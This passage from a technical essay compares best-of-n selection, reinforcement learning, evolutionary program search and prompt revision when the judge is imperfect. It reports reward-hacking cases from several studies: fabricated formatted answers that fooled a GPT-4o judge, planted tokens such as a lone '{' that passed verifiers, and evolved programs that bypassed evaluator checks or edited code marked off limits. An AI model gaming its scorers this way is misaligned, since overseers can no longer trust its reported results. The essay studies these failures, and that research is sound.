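If the developer trains a hundred models and keeps the one with the highest test score, the 50 per cent figure no longer applies, because precision at the very top of the scores may be higher or lower. In the last row of the table of errors, accepting every output that scores above 1 gives a precision of 62 per cent whatever the pool size, while taking the best of a hundred gives 11 per cent. With Gaussian errors, taking the best of a hundred would give the higher precision.

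Iyengar found both results with real judges. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the candidate answers, and the top-score rule used Weaver, a score that combines several weaker judges. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct 86 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent for choosing among answers that language-model judges accepted. On GPQA, the highest-scoring answer was correct only about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 49 per cent for accepting answers on a single judge's verdict.

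A pass mark can also make results worse, since it may leave the selector with no output to choose. In Iyengar's tests on software repairs, an AI agent that made one attempt per problem solved 32.5 per cent of the problems. Requiring a judge's approval lowered that to 25.1 per cent, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and the agent had no other attempt to use.

#### Independent draws

The calculation assumes that attempts fail independently. That is doubtful for training ideas, which may come from the same few people and share the same weaknesses. The difficulty of the problem also affects how many of the ideas would work. A run of failures suggests that the problem is hard, so it should make the developer more pessimistic about the whole list.

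Suppose half of all problems are easy, with 19 per cent of candidates good, and half are hard, with 1 per cent good. The average is still 10 per cent, and half of the candidates that pass on the first attempt are good. But if someone keeps generating candidates for each problem until one passes, the passing candidate is good for 68 per cent of the easy problems and 8 per cent of the hard ones, or 38 per cent overall. A candidate that passes after ten failures has only a 25 per cent chance of being good, because a problem with that many failures is probably hard.

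In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) observed that generating more candidates can make the chosen computer program worse. They had language models write 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks, and accepted the first program that passed the benchmark's own tests. These tests accept and reject programs as a learned judge does, although they are not learned. The researchers then checked whether the accepted programs were correct with a much larger set of tests. The models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

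The best number of attempts therefore depends on how much harm a wrong program does. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models Stroebl and colleagues compared, even though they ignored the computing time used. When the harm was great enough, it was best not to try at all. With further attempts, errors rose sharply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain why.

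Precision also changes with the generator. Iyengar measured how often HumanEval's tests accept a wrong program and found that the rate rose with the ability of the model that wrote it, from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. A stronger model's wrong programs are presumably closer to being right. The programs accepted from a stronger model can still be more reliable overall, because it writes fewer wrong ones. Similarly, with a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 reward models in the study accepted wrong answers from a larger model more often than from a smaller one. When Iyengar adjusted the mark so that 90 per cent of each generator's correct answers passed, the difference disappeared.

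#### Candidates that do not respond to the test

A school can learn which pupils spell well by giving a surprise test of ten words. If it publishes the words a week earlier and offers a prize, bad spellers memorise them and pass the same test as easily as good spellers, so a pass is no longer evidence that a pupil spells well.

A developer can weaken a test like this without meaning to. Most developers use earlier models' scores to choose what to try next, rather than picking ideas at random, and this can gradually favour ideas that do well on the test for the wrong reasons. This is a mild form of repeated selection, and the 50 per cent figure becomes less trustworthy the more the scores influence those choices.

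A developer can sometimes do better by training on a test than by keeping it out of training. The odds that an accepted model is good are the odds before the test multiplied by the ratio of good models' pass rate to bad models' pass rate. Training on the test may reduce that ratio to 1 but raise the initial odds. If it raised the share of good models from 10 to 60 per cent, 60 per cent of accepted models would be good even if every model were accepted, compared with 50 per cent using the untouched test. Whether training does this depends on whether the test rewards real improvement or only the appearance of it, which Bayes' rule can't determine.

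#### Errors that tests share

A second test is an obvious way to improve on 50 per cent. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, 90 per cent of the models that pass both will be good. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the figure stays at 50 per cent.

Real judges often share mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of them were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1 to 95.5 per cent, but also raised that of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent, so there was almost no net benefit. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single judge, and slightly more correct ones.

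### When most of the pool is bad

Suppose a filter accepts 90 per cent of good outputs and 10 per cent of bad ones, as the developer's test did, and 90 per cent of the outputs it receives are bad. Out of 100 outputs, it accepts 9 good ones and 9 bad ones. Out of a million, it accepts 90,000 of each. The two cases are equally good for a developer who needs one model, but in the second, people whose inboxes receive everything the filter accepts get 90,000 bad messages.

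Making outputs easier to generate often raises the share of bad ones as well as the total, because it adds bad outputs without adding good ones. Suppose the number of good outputs stays at 100,000 while the number of bad ones grows from 900,000 to 9.9 million, or 99 per cent of the pool. The filter still accepts 90,000 good outputs, but it also accepts 990,000 bad ones. Its precision falls from 50 to about 8 per cent, even though nobody has found a new exploit and the filter is as accurate on each kind of output as before. To get back to 50 per cent precision while accepting the same share of good outputs, it would have to cut its false-positive rate from 10 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

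## Selection compared with reinforcement learning

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning (RL) both make high-scoring outputs more common, and under some conditions they have almost the same target. But RL has to reach that target through training, which usually requires many accepted outputs and changes the model. The two methods can therefore differ in which of the judge's errors they exploit and in how long the exploit lasts.

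### What penalised RL aims for

RL with a KL penalty looks for the output distribution with the highest value of

average score − KL/λ

Here λ is the strength of optimisation, and a larger λ gives the penalty less weight. In the best possible distribution, each output's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(λ × score), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call this *exponential tilting*. If λ is 2 and one output scores one point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

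Wahi applies the tilt to the earlier example with five outputs. Under judge A, which overrates the two rarest outputs, average true quality rises from 0.31 to a peak of 0.67 as λ increases, then falls to 0.40 at λ = 20. Best-of-n peaked at 0.68, with eight draws. The tilt matches the average score of best-of-8 at a λ of about 5.7, where the two methods have almost the same KL divergence (1.10 nats for the tilt and 1.11 for best-of-8). Under judge B, which overrates the most common output, true quality falls from the start with both methods.

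No program can sample from the tilted distribution of a language model directly, because the rescaling would require a score for every possible text. RL approximates the distribution by training. Khalaf and colleagues approximate it by selection, with a method they call Best-of-Poisson. The program draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with the result as n. Averaging the usual density n u^(n−1) over these random values of n gives

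density of the winner's quantile = (μu + 1) e^(μ(u − 1))

This grows almost exponentially with u, as the tilt does when scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that case, Best-of-Poisson has a KL divergence within 0.007 nats of the tilt with the same average score. Ordinary best-of-n is nearly as close. Its largest gap is about 0.023 nats, at n = 3, and by n = 10 the gap is below 0.005. A developer can therefore preview the effect of different penalties without training a new model for each.

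The assumption of evenly spread scores affects the tilt but not best-of-n. A developer can make any set of scores without ties evenly spread by replacing each score with its quantile, but this changes how often the tilt returns each output. If judge A gave output 5 a score of 3 instead of 1, best-of-8 would still return it 3.9 per cent of the time, while the tilt at λ = 5.7 would return it over 99.9 per cent of the time, up from 5.4 per cent.

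### The same judges under both methods

Much later work builds on a comparison by Gao and colleagues. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference for true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of those labels to train smaller judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each judge, once by best-of-n and once by RL, and tracked the scores that the reference model gave its answers.

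True quality rose and then fell under both methods. The researchers described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. The square root is a natural measure of distance here, since moving a bell curve sideways by twice as much quadruples the divergence. With true quality set to 0 at the start, the fitted curves are

best-of-n: true quality = d(α − βd)

RL: true quality = d(α − β ln d)

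The constants α and β differ between methods and judges. Roughly, α measures how much true quality would rise with each step away from the start if the judge stayed reliable, and β measures how quickly the judge's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting height at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If quality peaks at 2 nats, or n = 19, the formula predicts that at 8 nats, or about n = 8,100, the selected output will be no better than a random draw.

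Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then found that it also predicted results well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The RL formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small changes.

Larger judges had a smaller β under both methods, which suggests that they stayed reliable further from ordinary outputs. More training data also helped, although judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because its outputs were better to begin with. The true quality of both models peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger one did not exploit the judge sooner.

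RL reached the same gain or loss in quality at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n. The divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, while that of RL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Some of the changes RL makes may add to the divergence without affecting either score. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimise.

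Best-of-n and RL look much more alike when true quality is plotted against the small judge's score instead of KL divergence. RL at first needs a larger rise in that score to match the true quality of best-of-n, but its true quality later reaches a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty to RL did not improve true quality at a given divergence. It only made training settle earlier, an effect similar to early stopping, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

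The RL formula also implies that updating the judge improves the result. If the developer collects new comparisons and retrains the judge k times at equal distances along the way, the final quality rises by βd ln k. This assumes that α and β stay the same each time and that the distances add up, but the researchers tested neither assumption. The experiment also measures only how far the small judges depart from the reference model, not how far the reference model departs from what people want.

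### A few enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail entirely when one error is far larger than all the others. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study scores that are the sum of true quality and an error. They prove that if the scores have heavy tails, some output distribution can reach any given average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original in KL divergence. If the heavy tail comes from the error, that distribution may be no better in true quality than the original.

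Reinforcement learning can raise the average score with little KL divergence by slightly increasing the probability of very rare, very large errors. Suppose errors follow Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, as in the earlier table. About one output in 900 million then has an error above 1,000. Raising the share of such outputs to one in 100 adds about 15 points to the average score and requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the share of outputs with errors above a million to one in 100,000 adds the same 15 points with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the errors were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, gaining 15 points would require over 110 nats.

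This proves that such distributions exist, but not that training finds them. An RL run can hardly reinforce an output that appears once in 900 million samples. Kwa and colleagues think the average score and the KL divergence are more likely to rise together, which might allow true quality to rise too. They also note that a score with an upper limit prevents the problem.

Selection has the same weakness if the developer keeps raising the score threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has much lighter tails, the average quality of outputs that pass the threshold approaches that of random draws as the threshold rises. Best-of-n behaved the same way in the previous section. When errors are independent and light-tailed, both penalised RL and a rising threshold keep improving true quality, without limit if quality has no upper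 bound.

The researchers examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B, to see which case applies in practice. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. A search for unusual strings with high scores also found nothing dangerous. Raising the best of these strings to 1 per cent of all outputs would have required more than 13 nats and increased the average score by only about 0.02.

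These results don't explain why true quality eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiment, since that shouldn't happen with light-tailed errors that are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent. Optimizing a language model toward high errors may also bring out features that make its answers worse. Alternatively, the judges in the earlier experiment may have had heavy-tailed errors, which a search of two reward models cannot rule out.

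### When a perfect ranking is not enough

If a judge ranks every output correctly, best-of-n always returns the best candidate in the pool, but RL can still be slow with such a judge. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time RL needs to raise true quality by a given amount depends on how much the judge's scores vary across the outputs the model usually produces. RL raises the probability of outputs that score above average and lowers that of the rest. If the common outputs have nearly the same score, each adjustment is tiny, even if the judge ranks them correctly.

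In their proof, the minimum training time scales as the variance of the scores to the power of −1/3, so a judge with a thousandth of the variance raises this minimum tenfold. They also tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, again with a strong reward model as the reference for true quality. One judge ranked outputs exactly as the reference did but gave them scores that were closer together. In RL, it improved true quality much more slowly than judges that ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of the model's own outputs correctly. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training with one of these imperfect judges worked better than training with the reference.

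That advantage may not last. With long enough training, true quality under the imperfect judges levelled off sooner and could start to fall. The best judge also differed between language models, because a judge's scores can vary widely across one model's usual outputs but barely across another's. An accuracy test can therefore favour the wrong judge for RL, although Razin and colleagues stress that accuracy still protects against reward hacking.

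### Which exploit RL finds first

RL can reinforce an exploit only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore expected exposure, the product of propensity and false-positive rate, to predict which exploit a model would take up first.

The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to solve mathematics problems. A judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward, with no KL penalty. Before training, the researchers submitted each of 14 known patterns to each of seven judges as the answer to 471 problems. The patterns included a lone "{", the word "True" and a bare claim that the answer was correct.

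The untrained model produced these patterns too rarely for RL to pick them up, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of them with examples of each pattern. They trained three versions of the model and gave each pattern a different percentage in each version. This changed how often the model produced a pattern but not how often a judge accepted it, so the researchers could tell whether propensity itself made a difference.

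The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each, with 256 answers per step. The model took up an exploit in 12 of the 21 runs that combined planted patterns with hard problems. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure took off first. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of the 12 runs and the highest propensity in only 2. No pattern took off if its exposure implied fewer than 1.92 accepted answers per step.

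The false-positive rate alone was still a good predictor of which patterns would spread. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.94 at separating patterns that spread from those that did not, compared with 0.97 for exposure. A judge's overall accuracy did not help predict exploitation. One judge, with a balanced accuracy of 97.9 per cent, led to exploitation in all three of its runs on hard problems. The model it was built from was less accurate, at 93.3 per cent, but led to exploitation in only one. The more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63 per cent of problems, and the less accurate one on 13 per cent.

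Ten further runs tested predictions the researchers had recorded in advance. In six, they planted only two patterns, chosen so that the one with higher exposure had either a lower propensity or a lower false-positive rate. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six. In the other four, a rule rejected one of the patterns, and exposure predicted the first exploit in three. When the rule blocked the pattern that had originally been the first exploit, another replaced it after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

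#### Why only hard problems were affected

None of the 12 runs on easy problems led to exploitation, even with exposures as high as 9.4 accepted answers per step. The likely reason is the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes eight answers to each problem, and GRPO rewards each answer according to how far its score is above the average of its group, measured in standard deviations. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, each accepted answer has an advantage of

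√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

If an exploit is the only one of eight answers that the judge accepts, it gets an advantage of about 2.5. If the judge accepts seven of the eight, each accepted answer gets 0.35. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, which could explain some of the difference.

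On hard problems, exploits also compete with fewer good answers under best-of-n, simply because the pool contains fewer of them. Best-of-n selects the highest-scoring candidate whatever its margin over the others, without comparing its score to an average.

#### One exploit or several hundred

In the main runs, the model had collected between 234 and 804 accepted examples of the pattern before exploitation rose sharply. Best-of-n needs only one in the pool, provided that the judge scores it highest. This comparison is an inference, because Lyu and colleagues did not test selection, but one of their checks illustrates it. They trained a model without planted patterns against one of the vulnerable judges. It produced 5 of the patterns in 76,800 answers and never learned to exploit the judge. If the same answers had been divided into pools, best-of-n could have returned all five, given a judge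 that ranked these patterns above everything else. The study's own judges only accept or reject, which would give best-of-n the partial protection described earlier.

Once exploitation begins, RL becomes more dangerous than best-of-n. Each exploit the judge accepts makes the next one more likely, until the pattern can appear in most of the model's answers, whereas best-of-n keeps finding it at the same rate.

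RL can also move from one exploit to another. Once most outputs in a group share a pattern, an output can score above average only by using something the judge accepts even more often. In several runs, a pattern with a higher false-positive rate spread after the first one and sometimes replaced it. Exposure before training did not predict these later changes.

The evidence comes from one small model, and the 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned versions of it. Because the patterns were planted, the experiments show what happens once a model has a habit, but not how often ordinary training data would create one.

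### An exploit that nobody planted

An accidental case shows that RL can discover an exploit without such help. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes 16 training runs that combined four language models with four mixtures of rewards. One run trained Qwen3-4B, with GPT-4o as the judge, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. After about 400 steps, the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a separate set of short factual questions, jumped from about 5 to about 95 per cent. None of the other 15 runs behaved like this.

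The model had learned to add headings, bullet points, bold text and sections labelled "Key context", some of them fabricated. In a sample of 150 SimpleQA answers from the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3 per cent correct, but only 6.7 per cent contained the reference answer. Before training, the figures were 5.3 and 8.0 per cent. Su does not explain why judged accuracy is much lower in the sample than on the training curve. The judge was largely consistent, giving the same verdict on at least 95 per cent of the answers in five repeated tests.

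Su then had GPT-4o reformat the answers without changing their content. This raised the original model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA from 5.3 to 17.3 per cent, so the judge favoured the formatting. Best-of-n could have exploited the same weakness by choosing whichever candidate happened to look most structured. But formatting alone may not explain all of the trained model's gain, because the original model's reformatted answers still scored much lower than the trained model's answers. After Su replaced the judge's long prompt with five lines instructing it to check only whether two answers meant the same thing, the problem did not return in later runs.

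### Does filtering keep score and quality together?

In December 2022, researchers on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety, disagreed about whether RL is inherently worse than filtering. Buck (2022) wrote in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* that RLHF seemed no worse than prompting or filtering for making a model helpful. A commenter, davidad, replied with a four-step argument.

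People's feedback is systematically wrong, davidad argued, because they prefer an impressive fabrication to "I don't know". In ordinary text, however, the features people reward, such as careful-looking reasoning, tend to occur with the features they want, such as consistency with the facts. A model trained on that text keeps some of this correlation. RL breaks the correlation by training the model to produce the rewarded features by any means, whereas filtering only chooses among outputs for which it still holds.

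Buck accepted the first two steps but doubted the rest. With a KL penalty, the ideal result of RL is the exponential tilt, which makes high-scoring outputs more common without changing the fraction of outputs at any given score that are true. The relationship between scores and true quality would then determine which method does more harm at a given score, and there would be no general reason to expect RL to be worse. Buck was not fully satisfied with this answer because it relied on the penalty.

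Sam Marks gave an example, worked out with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, in which RL does worse than selection. A model combines three components, of which one makes outputs both true and persuasive, one makes them only true, and one makes them only persuasive. The judge measures only persuasiveness. Suppose each component starts with a third of the weight and contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 1 for the first two components and 1.2 for the third. RL puts all the weight on the third component, which gives an average persuasiveness of 1.2 and a truth score of zero. The original model's outputs have an average truth score of 0.67, but a filter can select those with a persuasiveness of 1.2, which have an average truth score of 0.90.

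Paul Christiano objected that the conclusion is built into the example. The weights have to add up to 1, so this model cannot become more truthful and more persuasive at once, while a filter can select draws that happen to be both. Christiano argued that with a KL penalty, only such a limit on the model's abilities could produce the mismatch. Marks also doubted that the example explained the failures people had observed, since those occurred with best-of-n as well. If the persuasive component were much stronger, a filter would need an enormous number of draws to match the score that RL reaches.

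Another commenter, LawrenceC, agreed with Buck only as long as the judge made no huge errors. For example, a judge might give a million ordinary sentences scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and give one bad sentence 100,000. A filter that accepts any score above 99 would return the bad sentence about once in 10,000 times. No penalty makes the tilt work well here. At λ = 0.00014, the bad sentence makes up about half of all outputs, while an ordinary sentence that scores 100 is only 1.4 per cent more likely than one that scores 0. Capping the scores at 100 would solve this problem.

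Erik Jenner asked whether filtering seems safer only because people rarely filter hard enough to match the scores that RL achieves. Strong filtering can also reach outputs for which the judge is unreliable. davidad replied that some of the answers people like most would probably also be among the most useful, so even strong filtering need not sacrifice quality. Jenner came to agree that RL was probably worse, but was unsure by how much. If people prefer simple answers and the simplest ones tend to be false, both methods would fail, and the difference between them might not matter.

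Gao and colleagues' results give each side some support. Their RL runs had no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model, so they are relevant to the case that worried Buck. At first, best-of-n produced higher true quality at the same score, as davidad's argument predicts. But RL later reached a higher peak in true quality, which would be surprising if RL mainly broke the link between score and quality. Su's case fits davidad's account better, because the model learned to make its answers look good without improving them, though this happened in one run of 16.

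### Weights, selection and prompts

Wahi adds repeated prompt revision to the comparison. A misleading instruction in a shared prompt affects every later answer, whereas a misleading answer returned by best-of-n affects one user. The instruction is easy to read and remove, but its effects are harder to predict. One line can change a model's behaviour greatly and a long addition may do almost nothing, so a limit on the length of edits cannot replace a limit on KL divergence.

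None of the three methods is always the safest. Wahi models prompt revision in the five-output example as a tilt of limited strength in a fixed direction. Under judge A, this limit keeps the prompt from concentrating on the worst of the overrated outputs, and true quality ends at 0.60, compared with the 0.10 that best-of-n approaches. Under judge B, the exploit is already common, and the same limited change lowers true quality to 0.04. Real prompts may not behave like this model, but it shows why a more limited method is not necessarily less vulnerable.

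| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning | Repeated prompt revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Outputs that appear within n draws; none becomes more than n times as likely | Almost any output in principle, but in practice those the model produces often enough to reinforce | Whatever the unchanged model does under new instructions |
| Accepted exploits needed | One in the pool, if it has the highest score | 234 to 804 before onset in the main runs of Lyu and colleagues | One revision that raises the judge's average score |
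| Persistence | None in the generator; the same exploit can win again at the same rate | Stays in the weights and can carry over to new questions | Stays in the prompt until someone changes it |
| Where to inspect | The highest-scoring candidates in each pool | Accepted outputs before and during training, since the weights are hard to interpret | The revised text and the outputs it produces |
| What stops it | Fewer draws, or removing the exploit before ranking | Stopping early; blocking a pattern may only let another take over | Testing true quality before accepting a revision, and restoring the old prompt if it falls |

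## Repeated rounds in which winners are copied and varied

Reinforcement learning makes an exploit more common by changing the generator's weights, but copying can also make it more common without training. If people or programs build each round's candidates from the outputs that scored well in the last round, an exploit that scores well once will make up more of the next pool.

### How copying amplifies an exploit

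Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit, and the judge keeps exploits twice as often as other outputs. Someone then copies the kept outputs until the pool is full again, and the judge makes another selection. Each round doubles the exploit's odds, which are its share of the pool divided by the share of everything else. After t rounds,

odds = 2^t × 0.0001 / 0.9999

The exploit makes up about 1 per cent of the pool after seven rounds, 9 per cent after ten and 62 per cent after fourteen. A smaller advantage only delays its spread. If the judge keeps the exploit 10 per cent more often than other outputs, it passes half of the pool in round 97. Initial rarity also adds few rounds. An exploit that starts at one in a billion needs 30 rounds of doubling to pass half, only 16 more than one that starts at one in 10,000.

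Copying also removes the main protection of a threshold filter. Suppose the filter accepts 90 per cent of exploits and 45 per cent of everything else. If every candidate is a fresh draw from the same source, exploits make up 0.02 per cent of accepted outputs, however many candidates are drawn. But if the accepted outputs supply the next round's candidates, that share doubles each round. Exploits still displace only the kinds of output that the filter accepts less often, not good outputs that it accepts equally often.

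Keeping the top scorer works faster. Suppose each place in the next pool goes to the higher-scoring of two random candidates. In a very large pool, t rounds of this have the same effect as best-of-2^t, so 14 rounds match best-of-16,384. If the exploit scores highest, it fills 81 per cent of the pool after 14 rounds.

There is also an exact counterpart to RL with a KL penalty. If each output leaves copies in proportion to e^score, its share grows by that factor in every round, before rescaling:

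share after t rounds ∝ original share × e^(t × score)

This is the exponential tilt from the previous section, with λ = t. In the example with five outputs, true quality under judge A therefore peaks in the sixth round and then falls.

These calculations ignore chance, which matters in small pools. A pool of 1,000 candidates has about a 10 per cent chance of containing a one-in-10,000 exploit. Even if it does, a single exploit can die out in later rounds. If each copy leaves two copies on average, and the number follows a Poisson distribution, this happens about 20 per cent of the time.

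### What variation adds

Copying alone cannot produce an output that was missing from the first pool, but variation can. Suppose an exploit needs three unusual features, each of which appears independently in one draw in 1,000. All three appear together in only one draw in a billion. But if each feature raises the score by itself, a search can find one in about 1,000 draws, keep it, and look for the next among variations on the winner, which takes about 3,000 draws in total. If the judge rewards only the complete set, partial versions score no higher and this advantage disappears.

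Finding honest solutions also depends on the score rewarding partial progress. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner et al., 2026) describes a mathematician who wanted to solve a geometry problem with as few hyperplanes as possible. The search easily found the obvious answer and then stalled, because the score counted only whole hyperplanes and gave no credit for nearly managing with one fewer. The mathematician suggested adding partial credit. Partial credit can also guide a search towards an exploit.

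The mathematician was using AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. A language model edits a program, an evaluator scores the result, and the system stores the new program with its score. Later prompts include high-scoring stored programs, so the model builds on them even though its weights never change. OpenEvolve is a similar open-source system.

Many of these systems are designed to preserve variety. *MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) divides its programs among five populations, which exchange some of their best members every five generations. It also sorts programs into a grid by complexity, diversity and performance, and keeps the best one in each cell. This can stop copies of one design from replacing all the others, but the search still selects an exploit if it has the highest score.

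### Programs that exploited written evaluators

In the study by Bäuerle and colleagues, 11 mathematicians ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One reported that a program had created its own type of list and "updated the meaning of length". The evaluator is written code that AlphaEvolve cannot modify, but code that checks the length of such a list gets whatever number the program returns. Before each run, a language model checked the set-up for known loopholes. The mathematicians found this helpful, but new exploits still appeared during the runs. The researchers call reward hacking frequent but do not count the cases.

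Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) report scores for an exploit before and after its repair in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. A language model stores intermediate results for each part of a prompt in a KV cache, which uses a lot of memory. The researchers used OpenEvolve to find rules for deleting most of the cache with little loss of accuracy. Their evaluator was code that ran a benchmark using what remained in the cache.

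Two of four runs scored 95.6, as high as with no deletion, because the winning programs deleted nothing from the cache. An edit had removed the step that selected the most important entries, and the evaluator didn't check how many entries remained. After the researchers restored that step and added the missing check, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0 with 88 per cent of the cache deleted.

The same exploit appeared in a later run and displaced a legitimate program. At iteration 1,073, the leading program scored 90.7 while deleting 83 per cent of the cache. By iteration 1,264, a program that deleted nothing led with 95.6, and the search had discarded the legitimate one. The exploit changed a part of the program that the researchers had marked as off limits. OpenEvolve did not enforce the marks, and its default prompt did not mention them.

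Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, show how far an exploit can spread. One task was to schedule 300 transactions for the highest throughput. The evaluator, again written code, accepted schedules that included only three transactions, and one such schedule scored about five times as high as the best valid one. Only 3 of the 120 runs on this task ended with an exploit as their best program, but in the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the three-transaction exploit, and over a third of all candidates reached its score.

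Another task was to plan a low-cost data broadcast across a network. The evaluator took its prices from data the program submitted, so the program could misreport them. Rerunning the program gave the same false cost, and only a comparison with the real network revealed the error. Evaluators for two geometry tasks checked the submitted solutions properly, and none of the 240 runs on those tasks ended with an exploit.

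A score can also go wrong without a programming error. Li and colleagues evolved programs that reconstruct the early distribution of matter in the universe from a later one. They scored the programs with a written formula that averaged the correlation between the reconstruction and the truth over all scales, weighted equally. The resulting programs were slightly more accurate at small scales and much less accurate at large ones. This made them scientifically useless, because the signal that cosmologists wanted is mainly at large scales. The researchers solved the problem by adding a penalty for poor correlation there.

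*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports both an exploit and a problem with noise in Google DeepMind's work on probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations to detect harmful requests. The exploit arose when AlphaEvolve, which was also used to design probes, searched for prompts to test the defences. Some of its prompts were so long that they crashed the servers, and the scoring counted a missing response as a success. Counting it as a failure mitigated the problem. The researchers used a language model to check whether responses were harmful, but the flaw was in the written rule for missing responses.

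The search for probe designs scored about 2,500 designs with a written formula that combined error rates on labelled examples. Some designs scored well partly because of lucky random starting values. They improved less on the final tests than their search scores had suggested, although the search still closed about half the gap between the original design and the best possible probe. Copying a design does not reliably copy its luck, so this is noise and not an exploit. The researchers reduced the noise by training each design several times from different starting values.

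These flaws were all in written rules, so they are a poor guide to how often searches exploit learned judges. A missing check can give a program a very high score at once, and a programmer can often add the check in a few lines. A learned judge's errors are more often matters of degree, such as a preference for certain words or formatting. A search might come to exploit them through many small improvements, and a single extra rule can't remove them. But copying winners spreads outputs that exploit either kind of flaw in the same way, provided the judge gives similar outputs similar scores.

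### Revising a prompt against a learned judge

The prompt revision described at the start did use a language model as a learned judge. The revision used the judge's preferred vocabulary and raised the pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent with no gain in precision. Wahi treats this as evidence of an exploit, not as a measurement of how quality changes over a long series of revisions.

Prompt optimisation often works on one prompt at a time, but it still copies winners, because the program keeps a revision that scores well and makes the next change to that version. Errors can therefore accumulate. Limiting the size of each edit does not prevent this, because many small edits can add up to a large change. In one incident, incorrect labels also led to the removal of correct compliance rules from a prompt.

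Testing the new prompt on fresh cases would show whether it had memorised the old ones. It might not reveal a preference for certain vocabulary, because the same judge would score the fresh cases and could make the same mistake. Wahi also describes adding a few test cases whose official answers are deliberately wrong. A prompt that produces these wrong answers may have gained access to the official answers, but this check could easily miss a prompt that only imitates the judge's vocabulary.

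### Do the extra rounds help?

Repeated selection often finds little that independent sampling would miss. Oved and colleagues compared three evolutionary methods with independent sampling on five tasks, using the language model GPT-5 mini. Each evolutionary method produced 8,000 programs per task, in 40 separate runs, and independent sampling also produced 8,000. An evolutionary step uses about six times as many tokens as an independent sample because its prompt contains earlier programs, so independent sampling gets about six times as many attempts with the same number of tokens.

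After the researchers removed exploits, evolution beat sampling by 5 per cent or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of method and task, and sampling was slightly ahead in one. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Evolution won those by 23 to 28 per cent, probably because editing a good arrangement kept improving it.

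The difference in token cost explains only a small part of this result. With the same number of attempts, evolution's average advantage was 9 per cent, compared with 7 per cent at equal cost. Removing the transaction exploit had a much larger effect, reducing one method's apparent advantage on that task from fivefold to 2 per cent.

Evolution may do better in other settings. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution beat sampling by 30 per cent on average across three of the tasks. When the main comparison ended, evolution was still improving, while sampling had almost levelled off.

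The study doesn't show whether evolution is more likely than sampling to find an exploit. The fivefold advantage implies that none of the 8,000 independent programs contained an equally successful exploit. But only three evolutionary runs ended with an exploit on this task, out of 24,000 programs in total. If both approaches found exploits at that rate, 8,000 independent programs would contain one on average, and none about 37 per cent of the time. The generator also matters, since none of the 118 winning Gemini 2.5 Flash programs that the researchers checked used the transaction exploit.

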